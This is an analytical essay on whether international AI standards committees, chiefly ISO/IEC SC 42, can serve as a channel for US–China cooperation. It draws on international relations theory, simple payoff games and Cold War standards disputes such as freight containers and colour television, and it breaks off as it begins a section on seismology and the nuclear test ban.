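# Technical standards bodies as a channel for US–China cooperation on AI

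## The standards bodies and why their work counts as low politics

Technical standards bodies are organisations in which engineers, companies and governments agree on common terms, methods and requirements for a technology. The main international one for artificial intelligence is a committee called SC 42, where Americans and Chinese have worked together since its first meeting in 2018. It held its seventeenth plenary, a meeting of the whole committee, in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. Two Singaporean government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Enterprise Singapore, hosted it. In their opening-day press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), they said they expected over 250 experts and more than 35 national bodies, which represent countries in such committees, including those of the United States and China.

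Singapore had also proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking (running a system through a fixed set of tasks and scoring the answers) and red teaming (trying to make the system misbehave). The aim is to get results that other testers can reproduce and compare.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* describes a side event that some of the participants attended on the second day. One panel included Jesse Dunietz of NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the keynote speakers, David Filip, leads SC 42's working group on trustworthiness and works for Huawei's research centre in Ireland. Participants discussed testing methods and gaps in existing standards. The foundation's account does not mention chips, export controls or military uses, though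 a host is unlikely to report friction at its own event.

### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed terms, requirements, methods or guidance. For example, a sheet of A4 paper fits an A4 printer tray because the paper maker and the printer maker followed the same standard. Using a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. The formal definition in Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, also requires that the document rest on consensus and be approved by "a recognized body". Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues by an important part of those concerned, so a text can go forward even if some members still dislike it.

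ISO and the IEC, the two organisations behind SC 42, publish several kinds of document that reflect different levels of agreement, the highest being an international standard. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines by which an organisation keeps control of the AI it builds or uses.

A technical specification has a lower standing than an international standard. According to its help pages, ISO reserves it for work still under technical development and for cases where members cannot yet agree on an international standard. The committee publishes the text, collects feedback, and may later turn it into a full standard. A technical specification can still contain requirements. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) allows competing technical specifications with different technical solutions, provided that they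 do not conflict with an existing international standard. A committee divided between two methods can therefore publish both if each wins two thirds of the votes.

A technical report is purely informative. It may survey national practice or describe the state of the art, but it may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, and a simple majority is enough to publish it. This matters for rivals such as the United States and China, because a country that votes for a technical report does not commit its government or companies to do anything.

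A subject can move from one rank of document to a higher one. For example, SC 42 worked with an IEC subcommittee on a technical report about AI and functional safety, meaning whether a protective function, such as an emergency stop, works when needed. The partners then began a series of technical specifications. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives the next step as a discussion of a second edition, which might become an international standard. The process takes several years, and members have to agree to a little more at each step.

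### Who belongs to what

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are both non-governmental. In 1987 they set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is one of its subcommittees (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42). Two other organisations matter for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society.

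| Body | Members | Seat | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 170 national standards bodies | Geneva | Publishes standards for almost every industry; shares the AI work with the IEC |
| IEC | National committees from close to 170 countries | Geneva | Publishes electrical and electronic standards; shares the AI work with ISO |
| JTC 1 | National bodies | Secretariat in the United States | Oversees SC 42 and the other subcommittees on information technology |
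| SC 42 | National bodies: 49 P-members, 26 observers | Secretariat in Washington | Writes the international standards on AI |
| ITU | States, joined by companies and universities without the states' rights | Geneva | Issues recommendations; one working party covers the security of AI and cloud services |
| IEEE | Individual engineers; companies can also join its standards arm | New York | Publishes its own standards, among them a series on ethics in system design |

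The membership figures for the two parent organisations come from ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), and those for SC 42 come from its business plan. P-members are national bodies that have committed to take part in a committee's work and to vote, while O-members, or observers, follow the work.

The three bodies differ in who can be a member. Governments hold the seats in the ITU. The ITU's *电信标准化局第2/17号集体函* (2025), a circular letter calling the AI and cloud security working party to an online meeting, went first to member states' administrations and then to companies and academic members. Engineers can join the IEEE as individuals. SC 42 falls between the two because each country has one seat and one vote, but a ministry, an agency or a private association may hold the seat. ISO also lists the ITU and the IEEE as liaison organisations of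 SC 42, which contribute to its work without a vote.

A national body cannot know what every laboratory and company in its country thinks of a draft on data quality, so it relies on a mirror committee, a domestic group that studies the international drafts and works out a national position. The co-chairs of Singapore's mirror committee, for example, come from the accounting firm KPMG and the national programme AI Singapore, according to IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Technical Committee (AITC)*. The committee represents the country in SC 42 and recommends which international AI standards Singapore should adopt. The Singapore Standards it maintains now include ISO/IEC 42001.

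The US national body is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation in Washington. The American group that mirrors JTC 1 is INCITS. China's national body is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a state agency. Below it, a committee founded in 1983, SAC/TC28, mirrors JTC 1, according to SESEC (2025), a post through which European standards organisations follow Chinese work. The mirroring has two gaps, one of which is SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for information security, which in China falls to the cybersecurity committee TC260. The Chinese mirror of SC 42 is SAC/SC 42. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

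A private association represents the US and an organ of the state represents China, but both delegations are mixed. When JTC 1 met in Chengdu in November 2025, a CESI vice president led a Chinese delegation of 29 experts from industry, universities and research institutes, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. The US government sends people too, as Dunietz's presence in Singapore shows. The two sides still differ in who picks the delegation and who can give it instructions.

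### How SC 42 began

ISO/IEC JTC 1 held its 2017 annual plenary in Vladivostok in October, hosted by the Russian national committee and attended by more than 80 experts from 18 countries. It decided there to create a subcommittee on artificial intelligence to consider topics including terminology, reference architecture, security, fuzzy logic, machine learning and risk mitigation. The same resolution appointed Wael William Diab of the United States as chair. ANSI supplied the committee manager, Heather Benko, and the secretariat, which runs ballots, documents and meetings.

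The decision still needed approval from the boards that oversee technical work in ISO and the IEC. According to the committee's own history (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), the boards considered it in November 2017, and ISO's board sent back comments. The new committee responded to them at its first meeting, in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. It also passed resolutions there to include societal concerns in its programme of work and to endorse the transfer of JTC 1's existing work on big data to SC 42. The boards finished ratifying the decision in May 2018, although ISO's page lists 2017 as the year of creation.

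The committee has had a Russian host, held its first meeting in China and its second plenary in Sunnyvale, California, and has an American chair and secretariat. This mix is only limited evidence of cooperation, because committees routinely rotate their venues and an office that goes to an American in one committee may go to a Chinese engineer in the next. But the arrangement has lasted. Diab's term runs to the end of 2027, and the number of national bodies in the committee grew by about 15 per cent, to 75, in the year its 2025 business plan covers. The committee also has more than 800 individual experts. About half of the roughly 250 people at a typical plenary now attend online.

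### Low politics, and the claim to test

International relations scholars distinguish high politics from low politics. High politics covers whatever a state ties to its survival or security, such as war, alliances and nuclear weapons. Low politics covers the rest, which states treat as technical or economic, such as postal rates, weather data and plug shapes. Governments can move a subject from one category to the other, because the division depends on how they treat it.

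The Danish scholar Ole Wæver coined the term securitization for the process in which a government or another influential speaker presents an issue as a threat to security, an audience accepts this, and measures that would otherwise look excessive seem justified. Desecuritization is the reverse, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining. Filip's position can be seen as either a technical or a security matter. The Irish national body nominated him, and he leads a group that drafts texts on matters such as bias and robustness, so his post can be seen as a technical appointment. But his employer is part of a Chinese company on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods and technology without a licence. An official who starts from that fact will see his post as a security question.

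There are fair reasons to count SC 42's work as low politics. Its documents are voluntary, and foreign ministries do not hold the seats. Much of the programme covers vocabulary, data quality, management routines and collections of use cases, which are unlikely to reach heads of government. Its meetings also seem to produce little open conflict. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions from the meeting in Versailles and treats a unanimous vote as the normal case, marking only the exceptions. This unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chair who seeks it has good reason to settle or postpone disputes before the vote.

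Membership has also survived events that broke other ties. The record of JTC 1's May 2026 plenary in São Paulo lists China, the Russian Federation and the United States as P-members, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Staying on the list takes little effort, though, so the list shows only that none of the three has left or been expelled. It doesn't show how much they cooperate.

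The case against treating this work as low politics is that both governments regard AI as a source of national power, which plug shapes never were, and that standards are moving closer to regulation. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported from Singapore that officials at the plenary said technical standard-setting and regulatory policy were increasingly converging. If regulators rely on a standard, whoever shapes it also shapes the regulation, so governments have a reason to care about clauses they once left to engineers.

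The claim that standards bodies offer a channel for US–China cooperation on AI has two parts, which its proponents often conflate. The first is that the work stays technical while the two states compete. Bloc voting would count against this, as would government instructions unrelated to the text of a standard, or laws that bar one side's engineers from taking part. The second is that the two states can use the channel to work on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm from causes such as AI-assisted weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems.

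If standards work is calm because its subjects are modest, it might not stay calm once someone submits a proposal on how to test a model for help with weapons, a subject that states guard. The two countries could still agree on a red-teaming method in a committee and keep the dangerous test questions and the results to themselves, since the method is in principle much the same whether the tester is looking for insulting answers or for instructions to build a pathogen. How much this would help depends on whether a method is worth much without the questions.

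SC 42 has so far dealt with such matters only indirectly. The new work in its 2025 business plan includes AI incident reporting, resilience assessment and risks in generative AI, all of which could be relevant to serious harm but are not specifically about it. The plan also includes examples of the road maps that the committee's subgroups draw up each year. Working Group 5 listed a "potential AGI related topic" in the row for five years or more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The group deals with computational approaches and had a Chinese convenor on the committee's most recent published list of officers.

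## Why experts from rival states might keep cooperating

American and Chinese engineers have kept meeting in SC 42 through years of tariffs and export controls. Scholars of international relations offer three explanations for this kind of cooperation. Functionalists expect practical work on shared problems to build trust and lead to cooperation in other areas. A later school attributes cooperation to beliefs that experts share across borders. Other scholars see standards work as bargaining, in which the parties cooperate because failing to agree would leave them worse off.

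### Functionalism and spillover

David Mitrany, a British scholar, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when governments were planning what should replace the League of Nations. He thought that plans for a world federation wrongly began with sovereignty, the matter on which states were least willing to move. He proposed starting with needs that states already shared, such as railways, shipping and disease control, and giving each task its own organisation with only the powers it required. As these organisations multiplied, people in many countries would come to depend on them, and war would become harder to start because it would disrupt services that everyone used. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

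SC 42 is close to what Mitrany had in mind. It has one task, and its members can draft a definition of machine learning without first settling questions of sovereignty. But Mitrany did not show why successful cooperation on railways should change how governments behave over borders or weapons.

In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), the Berkeley political scientist Ernst Haas rejected Mitrany's sharp separation of welfare from power, since governments decide for political reasons which tasks to hand over. In his account, cooperation arises when separate interests converge and doesn't require devotion to the common good. His theory, neofunctionalism, is best known for the idea of spillover, in which cooperation on one task creates pressure for cooperation on another. The pressure can be technical. For example, differing rail freight rates distorted the European common market for coal and steel,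 which gave member countries a reason to coordinate transport as well. The pressure can also be political, when officials and interest groups gain a stake in the new organisation and push for it to do more.

Haas argued that cooperation among experts depends on their task being specific enough for governments to delegate and important enough for organised groups to care about. The experts also need links to people with power. People apply lessons from one field to another only if they expect to gain there too.

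Haas tested the theory on the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards. According to Ruggie and colleagues' (2008) introduction to a reissue of *Beyond the nation state*, he examined how far member states and staff agreed on the ILO's mission, and how independent its secretariat was from governments. He concluded that the ILO had produced a meaningful body of labour law by coordinating governments, employers and unions, but not that it had lifted its members out of national politics.

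SC 42 meets some of these conditions better than others. Its task is specific and large companies care about the result, but it has little independent staff or authority with which to enlarge its own role. Technical spillover is plausible between closely related tasks. Testers need agreed terms before they can compare results, so work on vocabulary creates demand for work on testing. It's much harder to find a technical reason why agreement on a test method would lead to limits on what a government may build.

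John Ruggie, a student of Haas, used his teacher's ideas when he worked for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. One was to separate the technical side of an issue from its effects on power and on who gets what. Ruggie's experience suggests that officials of an international organisation, as well as governments, can move a subject towards low politics.

### Epistemic communities

Peter Haas, Ernst's son, took a different starting point. Governments often do not know what their interests are on a technical subject, so they ask people who seem to know. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called such people an epistemic community if they have recognised expertise in a field and four things in common:

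- They hold the same normative beliefs, which give them a reason to act.
- They hold the same causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field and which policies would help.
- They accept the same tests of validity, so they can agree on what counts as evidence.
- They pursue a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at those problems in the belief that human welfare will improve.

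Peter Haas describes three steps by which experts come to influence governments. Uncertainty, often after a shock, makes leaders look for advice. The experts interpret the problem for them. If some of the experts then take posts in ministries or international secretariats, their view becomes part of the routine there and may outlast the balance of power that first allowed it. One of his examples is the group of experts who worked to protect the ozone layer. The damage was invisible, and its consequences were uncertain. The experts explained the cause, and officials in several countries then worked out what their own governments should want.

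Leaders may also use experts for their own ends. Some contributors to the issue expected officials to defer to whoever gave credible advice, while others expected officials to accept only advice that served their existing goals. Peter Haas allowed for both, and added that experts whom politicians call in for tactical reasons sometimes push policy in directions the politicians never intended.

He also drew up a chart, useful for judging SC 42, that separates epistemic communities from similar groups. Members of a profession share causal beliefs but need not share values. Members of an interest group share values or interests but not necessarily an understanding of causes. He also offers a test. If evidence undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

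By this chart, most of SC 42's experts look more like a profession than an epistemic community. They have broadly similar training and can argue about whether a benchmark measures what its designers claim, but an engineer from an American cloud company and one from a Chinese state institute may not want the same policy. Peter Haas thought cross-border collaboration strongly suggests an epistemic community when no material interest binds the participants. Many people in SC 42 work for companies that sell the products under discussion, so their collaboration is weaker evidence of one.

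The most relevant case for rival powers is nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating it. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience and relied on strategists' models and abstract theories. One counterintuitive conclusion was that missile defences can make both sides less safe, because each side builds more missiles to get through them. The US government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on such ideas, which led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limiting these defences. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

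Adler's case is encouraging for the second part of the claim about AI, because its subject bore on survival as directly as any can. But the community began within one country and had its main effect through one government, and its members advised on security from the start rather than first cooperating on ordinary technical standards. Adler also found that the community was a collection of factions united mainly against their rivals, so experts may need less agreement than Peter Haas's four features suggest. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. That leaves little systematic evidence on how often expert communities fail, or on engineers whom companies pay to attend standards meetings.

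### A bargain that holds by itself

Neither theory deals much with disagreement over which standard to choose. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner studied this problem in broadcasting, telecommunications, remote sensing and the allocation of radio frequencies. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he argued that states in these fields disagreed about which of several mutually beneficial deals to choose, rather than failing to find one. Economists call such a set of deals the Pareto frontier, on which nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse.

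Suppose the United States prefers standard A and China prefers standard B, each perhaps because its own companies already use it. Both gain if their products work together. In this game, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
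| **United States uses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If both countries use standard A, China would prefer that both use standard B, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 3 to 1. If both use B, the United States would prefer A but would lose the same amount by switching alone. Each outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The agreement needs no inspectors or penalties, which suits a voluntary standard.

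The hard part is getting both countries to choose the same standard. If they choose without talking, the game also has an equilibrium in which each picks its own favourite with a probability of 60 per cent. They then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each can expect a payoff of 2.2, which is less than the 3 a country gets if both use its rival's favourite. If they met and tossed a coin to choose the standard, each could expect 3.5. A committee can therefore benefit both sides a lot, even if they compete inside it and neither trusts the other.

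Power affects which standard they choose. Krasner noted that a strong state can decide who takes part, move first, or change the payoffs by tying the issue to another one. If American companies install A across the world before the committee meets, China's best reply is to adopt A too and accept a payoff of 3. A country therefore has good reason to bring a finished proposal to a new committee.

In *Setting International Standards: Technological Rationality or Primacy of Power?* (2003), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe doubted that economic power sufficiently explains how international standards are set. Until the 1980s, they write, standards were mainly a matter for firms and private national bodies. International standards gained political importance when differing national standards became barriers to trade, though they still looked technical. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli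 found that a country's influence depends on whether its own standards organisations can supply timely information and speak with a single voice. They mainly compared the United States with Europe, but the finding matters for China too. A state agency may find it easier to produce one national position than ANSI does, because ANSI has to reconcile many private organisations, but the agency's position may not be timely or technically good.

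### A bargain that does not

The second game concerns restraint. Suppose a standard required developers to delay a powerful model until it passed an expensive safety test. Each country would like both to comply, but would prefer to release its own models while the other waits.

| | China complies | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

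The choice of whether to comply with the rule is a prisoner's dilemma. If China complies, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by breaking the rule and 3 by keeping it. If China does not comply, the United States gets 2 by breaking the rule and 1 by keeping it. The United States therefore does better by breaking the rule in either case, and China faces the same choice. Both break it and get 2, although both would get 3 if they complied. An excellent text, approved unanimously by the engineers, would not by itself change these payoffs.

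Repetition can help. Suppose the countries face this choice every year, and each will stop complying for good once it catches the other cheating. Cheating gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Compliance is then worthwhile if a country values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If cheating stays hidden for two years, the country must value next year's payoff at least about 71 per cent as much. Restraint therefore depends on how quickly cheating is detected, and a common test method could help with that if each side can see the other's results. A penalty that reduced the violator's payoff by more than 1 would also make compliance worthwhile, but a committee that writes voluntary standards cannot impose one on a state.

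Experts could make a larger difference by changing what leaders believe about the payoffs. Suppose they persuade both governments that racing ahead alone carries a serious risk of losing control of the system, and is therefore worth 2.5 rather than 4. Each government's best reply to a rival that keeps the rule is then to keep it too, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual non-compliance remains one as well, so each side still needs confidence in the other. Adler's strategists did roughly this with missile defence. Doing the same for AI would depend on whether experts in the two countries share a causal belief about the danger strongly enough to convince both governments.

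### Objections

James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, objected that experts bargain too, seeking allies to help get the policy they want adopted. In Sebenius (1992), *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, he also criticised analysts who treat cooperation as yes-or-no, because this hides how the parties divide the gains and how much they leave unclaimed. He added that simple games like the two above leave out uncertainty.

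Peter Haas could accept most of this, since experts in his own account build coalitions and help politicians anticipate conflicts. An expert can sincerely believe something and still bargain for it. The criticism of yes-or-no measures is more serious. A committee that wants agreement can always find a text weak enough for everyone to accept, and a unanimous vote for it would count as a success under such a measure. To judge cooperation in SC 42, one has to look at what a document requires as well as how members voted on it.

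Realists, who hold that states care above all about power and survival, doubt that habits of technical cooperation spread to security. Peter Haas himself cites early studies that support them. These found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy in technical areas than on security, and grew more reluctant as they saw the political drawbacks. He concluded, "contrary to the hopes of functionalists such as David Mitrany", that technical issues had turned out much like high politics. Voluntary standards arguably require states to give up much less autonomy than the arrangements in those studies did, but this also makes them a poor test of whether states will give up anything important.

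Realists add that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more. In 1988 Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, expressed this as a formula in which the value of a deal to a state is its own payoff minus the rival's lead, with the lead multiplied by a number for how much the state minds it. In the first game, if both adopt A, China gets 3 and trails by 1. Having no common standard is worth 1 to China, so it accepts A as long as the multiplier is below 2. Suppose instead that the winning standard brings a large share of the market, and the payoffs become 6 for the winner and 1.5 for the loser. The loser then trails by 4.5 and refuses once the multiplier passes about 0.11, so even mild concern about the rival's lead can block a deal that makes both sides better off.

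A third objection is that experts depend on whoever sends them. Under ISO's rules, working group members are meant to act in a personal capacity, but national bodies appoint them and employers pay their salaries and travel. Peter Haas accepted that a common faith in scientific method does not protect experts from pressure by their institutions, but he expected common values to outweigh that pressure in a true epistemic community. If SC 42's experts are closer to a profession, common values protect them less. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, also finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive standardisation there.

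Experts' dependence on their governments can also help cooperation. If nobody important listens to an expert, her agreement makes no difference, which is why Ernst Haas wanted experts to have links to power. An engineer with ties to a ministry is less free to compromise, but any compromise she reaches is more likely to take effect.

### What the evidence would have to look like

If the bargaining account is right, cooperation should hold on vocabulary and on interfaces, the agreed ways in which two systems connect. In these areas both countries gain a lot from using the same standard, and they gain only slightly less if the other side's version is chosen. American and Chinese delegates would then back the same texts, and both countries would adopt them with few changes. Persistent bloc voting on definitions would be evidence against the account, as would incompatible national vocabularies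 issued after an international one exists.

Cooperation is likely to weaken where a standard shifts market share, for example by favouring one company's patents or deciding whose products pass certification. Likely signs are contested ballots, long delays, competing technical specifications and attempts to move the work to a body where one side has more support. If American companies are on both sides of a dispute, the dispute is probably commercial. If companies side with others from their own country even when their products would suggest otherwise, rivalry between the states is the better explanation.

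Cooperation is likely to fail when a standard would require countries to hold back and give up an advantage. Members may never propose such a standard, may reduce it to guidance, or may approve it and then ignore it. This prediction would be wrong if both countries enforced a rule that hurt their own companies, and each kept it because the other did. Identical rules alone would not disprove it, because each government might want the rule whatever its rival did.

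Functionalists would expect cooperation to expand over time, with the people who had agreed on vocabulary moving on to testing and later to limits. This would show up in the committee's programme of work. The theory of epistemic communities would be supported by evidence that experts from both countries give their governments the same unwelcome advice, and that some of them oppose the interests of the companies that employ them.

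## East–West work on standards and measurement in the Cold War

The Cold War offers a test of these predictions, because American and Soviet engineers belonged to the same standards bodies throughout it. The main history of those bodies is *Engineering Rules* (2019), by the management historian JoAnne Yates and the political scientist Craig Murphy. According to a summary by CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, the book argues that standardizers "transcended Cold War divisions" after the Second World War. This is true of membership, but the results were more mixed. Delegates from the two blocs agreed on a standard freight container, failed to agree on a standard for colour television, and spent twenty years designing a system to detect nuclear explosions.

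### How the Soviet Union took its seats

The oldest standards body shared by the United States and the Soviet Union was the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, created by the Metre Convention of 1875. Russia and the United States were among the treaty's seventeen original signatories, and the Soviet government recognised it in 1925. Member states pay for the Bureau, which kept the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram. In 1960 they adopted the International System of Units, the modern form of the metric system. Neither side had anything to lose from a common kilogram, so their shared membership is weak evidence that rivals can agree when something is at stake.

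The Russian Empire joined the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1911, five years after its founding, and the Soviet Union later took over the seat, according to the Russian Standardization Institute.

Joining ISO took the Soviet Union more bargaining. ISO grew out of a wartime committee through which the Allies coordinated their standards. *Coordinating International Standards* (Yates and Murphy, 2007) reconstructs the founding talks from the minutes of the American and international bodies. A Soviet representative came to one of the early meetings without realizing he hadn't been invited, and the other delegates let him stay. In the summer of 1946, a month before a planning meeting in Paris, Moscow announced that it would take part in all important international technical meetings.

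The Soviet delegates then demanded permanent seats on ISO's council for five powers, as in the UN Security Council, and equal standing for Russian with English and French. They settled for an arrangement in which China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their seats for five years, after which every seat rotated. The founders made Russian an official language on condition that the Soviet member did the translating. The status of Russian worried a committee of the American Standards Association, ANSI's forerunner, but the association's leaders preferred an imperfect organisation to none and ratified the constitution that November. Russian gained fully equal status only in 1954.

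In *Friendship Among Equals* (1997), ISO's book of recollections, Willy Kuert, a Swiss delegate at its founding conference in London, remembered the Russian delegates as reasonable, friendly and full of good ideas. He had heard that one couldn't talk to Russians about anything. He also recalled that people from the embassy collected the delegates every evening before they could mix with anybody.

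Over the same period the Soviet Union withdrew from the talks that created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which it condemned in 1947 as "branches of Wall Street". Yates and Murphy find it perhaps surprising that the private-sector leaders who dominated the ISO talks accommodated Moscow more easily than government negotiators did. One likely reason is that until 1971 ISO published only "Recommendations", which national bodies could adopt or ignore.

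Soviet engineers went on to hold senior posts. ISO's list of presidents includes Andrey Viatkine, from 1962 to 1964, a term that included the Cuban missile crisis, and Vasili Boitsov, from 1977 to 1979. Moscow hosted a conference for developing countries in 1967 and the first meeting of ISO's committee on standards information in 1968. Yates told MIT Sloan that both ISO and the IEC made a concerted effort to keep the Soviet Union in.

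Divided countries were a problem because ISO admits only one organisation per country, according to its Swiss member, SNV. The Chinese body that helped to found ISO belonged to the Nationalist government, which lost the mainland in 1949. Its membership lapsed in 1950 over unpaid dues, so ISO did not yet have to choose between Beijing and Taipei. Beijing joined the IEC in 1957 but stayed out of ISO until 1978. Olle Sturen, ISO's Swedish secretary-general, recalled that the approach came through an Australian colleague whom China had invited that year to talk about cooperation. Sturen then made an official visit, and China soon became active in ISO. Taiwan has no member in ISO today.

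The West German standards institute, now called DIN, joined ISO in 1951. East Germany had to wait longer to join bodies whose members were states. It and West Germany entered the United Nations in 1973, after settling their relations by treaty, and joined the disarmament committee in Geneva in 1975.

### The freight container

Dockers once loaded ships one sack or crate at a time. Steel containers that cranes can move between lorries, trains and ships save most of that labour, but only if they fit all three in every country on the route. Many shipping companies put off buying containers because choosing the wrong size would have wasted their money.

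Vince Grey, an American marine engineer, recalled in ISO's book that he helped bring together American organisations with an interest in containers in late 1957. A committee of 75 trade associations and technical societies drew up a national standard. The Americans then proposed an ISO committee and offered their standard as its first working document.

The metal fittings at a container's corners bear its weight, so they have to withstand the roughest handling on any member country's railway. American goods wagons had cushioned couplers, which softened the impact when wagons ran into one another. In other countries the impacts were harder and fell in different places. The committee agreed on test loads that covered these conditions, and in 1965, while the delegates were meeting in The Hague, engineers in Detroit applied them to the American fitting. The fitting failed, so a small group that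 included executive vice-presidents of the companies concerned designed a stronger one, which the committee adopted.

The American delegates proposed container lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. Countries on the metric system wanted the sizes that European railways already used, and the Soviet delegates wanted the Eastern European ones. To avoid a dispute, the ISO committee published all three sets in one standard, as Series 1, 2 and 3. Buyers chose Series 1 for the new traffic, and several meetings later the committee dropped the other two. At a meeting in Moscow in 1967, the committee completed the documents buyers needed to ask for "an ISO container", and orders followed at once. From the early 1970s, Soviet railways carried such containers between Japan and Europe on the Trans-Siberian line.

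Grey was not a neutral witness, since he served as the committee's secretary, then head of the American delegation, then chairman, and his side's sizes won. But he also described how the American fitting failed, which makes the rest of his account more credible. The agreement needed no enforcement because each side preferred its own container but gained more from a common one. Publishing all three series worked because delay did little harm. The Soviet Union could keep its own containers for domestic traffic while customers elsewhere decided which to use. It would not have worked if every port had needed a different kind of crane for each series.

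### Colour television

The choice of a colour television system came before the International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR), the part of the ITU that dealt with radio. Black-and-white sets were already common, and a colour broadcast had to carry the old picture plus two extra signals for colour. Three systems did this in different ways:

- NTSC, the American system, sends both colour signals at once on a single wave. The wave's phase, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle, sets the hue. If the phase shifts on the way to the receiver, faces turn green or purple.
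- PAL, from West Germany, works like NTSC but reverses one of the signals on every second line of the picture, so that an error on one line cancels the error on the next.
- SECAM, from France, sends one colour signal per line, in turn. The receiver stores each until the next line brings the other, so a phase shift does no harm.

Radio-Electronics' *Color Television Systems* (1966) credited SECAM with simplicity, since viewers had no colour controls to adjust, and PAL with more stable colour, so an engineer could have argued for either on technical grounds.

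Governments intervened in the choice of a colour television standard. In March 1965, two days before a CCIR meeting opened in Vienna, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would adopt SECAM, the French system. A film report held by INA, the French broadcasting archive, covers the signing by Alain Peyrefitte, the French information minister, and the Soviet diplomat Sergei Vinogradov. President Charles de Gaulle was seeking closer ties with Moscow, and French and West German companies each held patents on their own country's system. Leslie Hayes, the CCIR's temporary manager, told the delegates in Vienna that its recommendations "must necessarily be based on technical reflections". According to *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)*, a history of the dispute, he thought the reminder useful because members had often questioned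 the CCIR's technical role.

Delegates tried again to agree on a common colour television standard in Oslo from 22 June to 22 July 1966. Shortly before the meeting, the British broadcaster Stuart Hood (1966), in *The Colour War*, called hope of an agreement fragile because meetings in 1964 and 1965 had both broken down. The Oslo meeting also ended without agreement. Time magazine reported a few weeks later that sixteen nations, including the Soviet Union and nine East European communist states, backed SECAM. Twelve West European countries, including the United Kingdom, chose PAL, and five more were undecided.

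Neither system was ready for full-scale use. The magazine reported that France's only working colour set-up was a closed-circuit link between the paddock and the betting windows at Longchamp racecourse. Few people therefore owned equipment that the wrong choice would have made worthless, and the risk of such losses is usually the best commercial reason for refusing to switch. The governments were instead protecting future licence income, national industry and, for France, a diplomatic opening to the East.

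The Cold War blocs only partly caused the split over colour television standards. The original quarrel was between France and West Germany, both members of the Western alliance, and the French–Soviet agreement was itself East–West technical cooperation. The 1964 meeting had already failed when that agreement was signed, so the agreement was not the only cause. But it fixed the Soviet position, and with it the votes of several other states, before the engineers in Vienna had compared the systems. East Germany began colour broadcasting in SECAM in 1969, and viewers there saw West German programmes in black and white unless their sets could also decode PAL, the West German system.

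In 1969, three years after the Oslo meeting failed to agree on a single colour television standard, Sturen told ISO's council that technical nationalism had disappeared. He was speaking of ISO, where companies and standards institutes did most of the work. The television question had been handled by a different body, in which governments held the seats.

### Seismologists and the test ban

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. To locate either one, a seismologist has to work out four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), which takes at least four arrival times from instruments in different places. Telling an explosion from an earthquake is harder. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault, so an explosion tends to produce weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the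 earth's interior are equally strong. No single country could place instruments everywhere it needed them.

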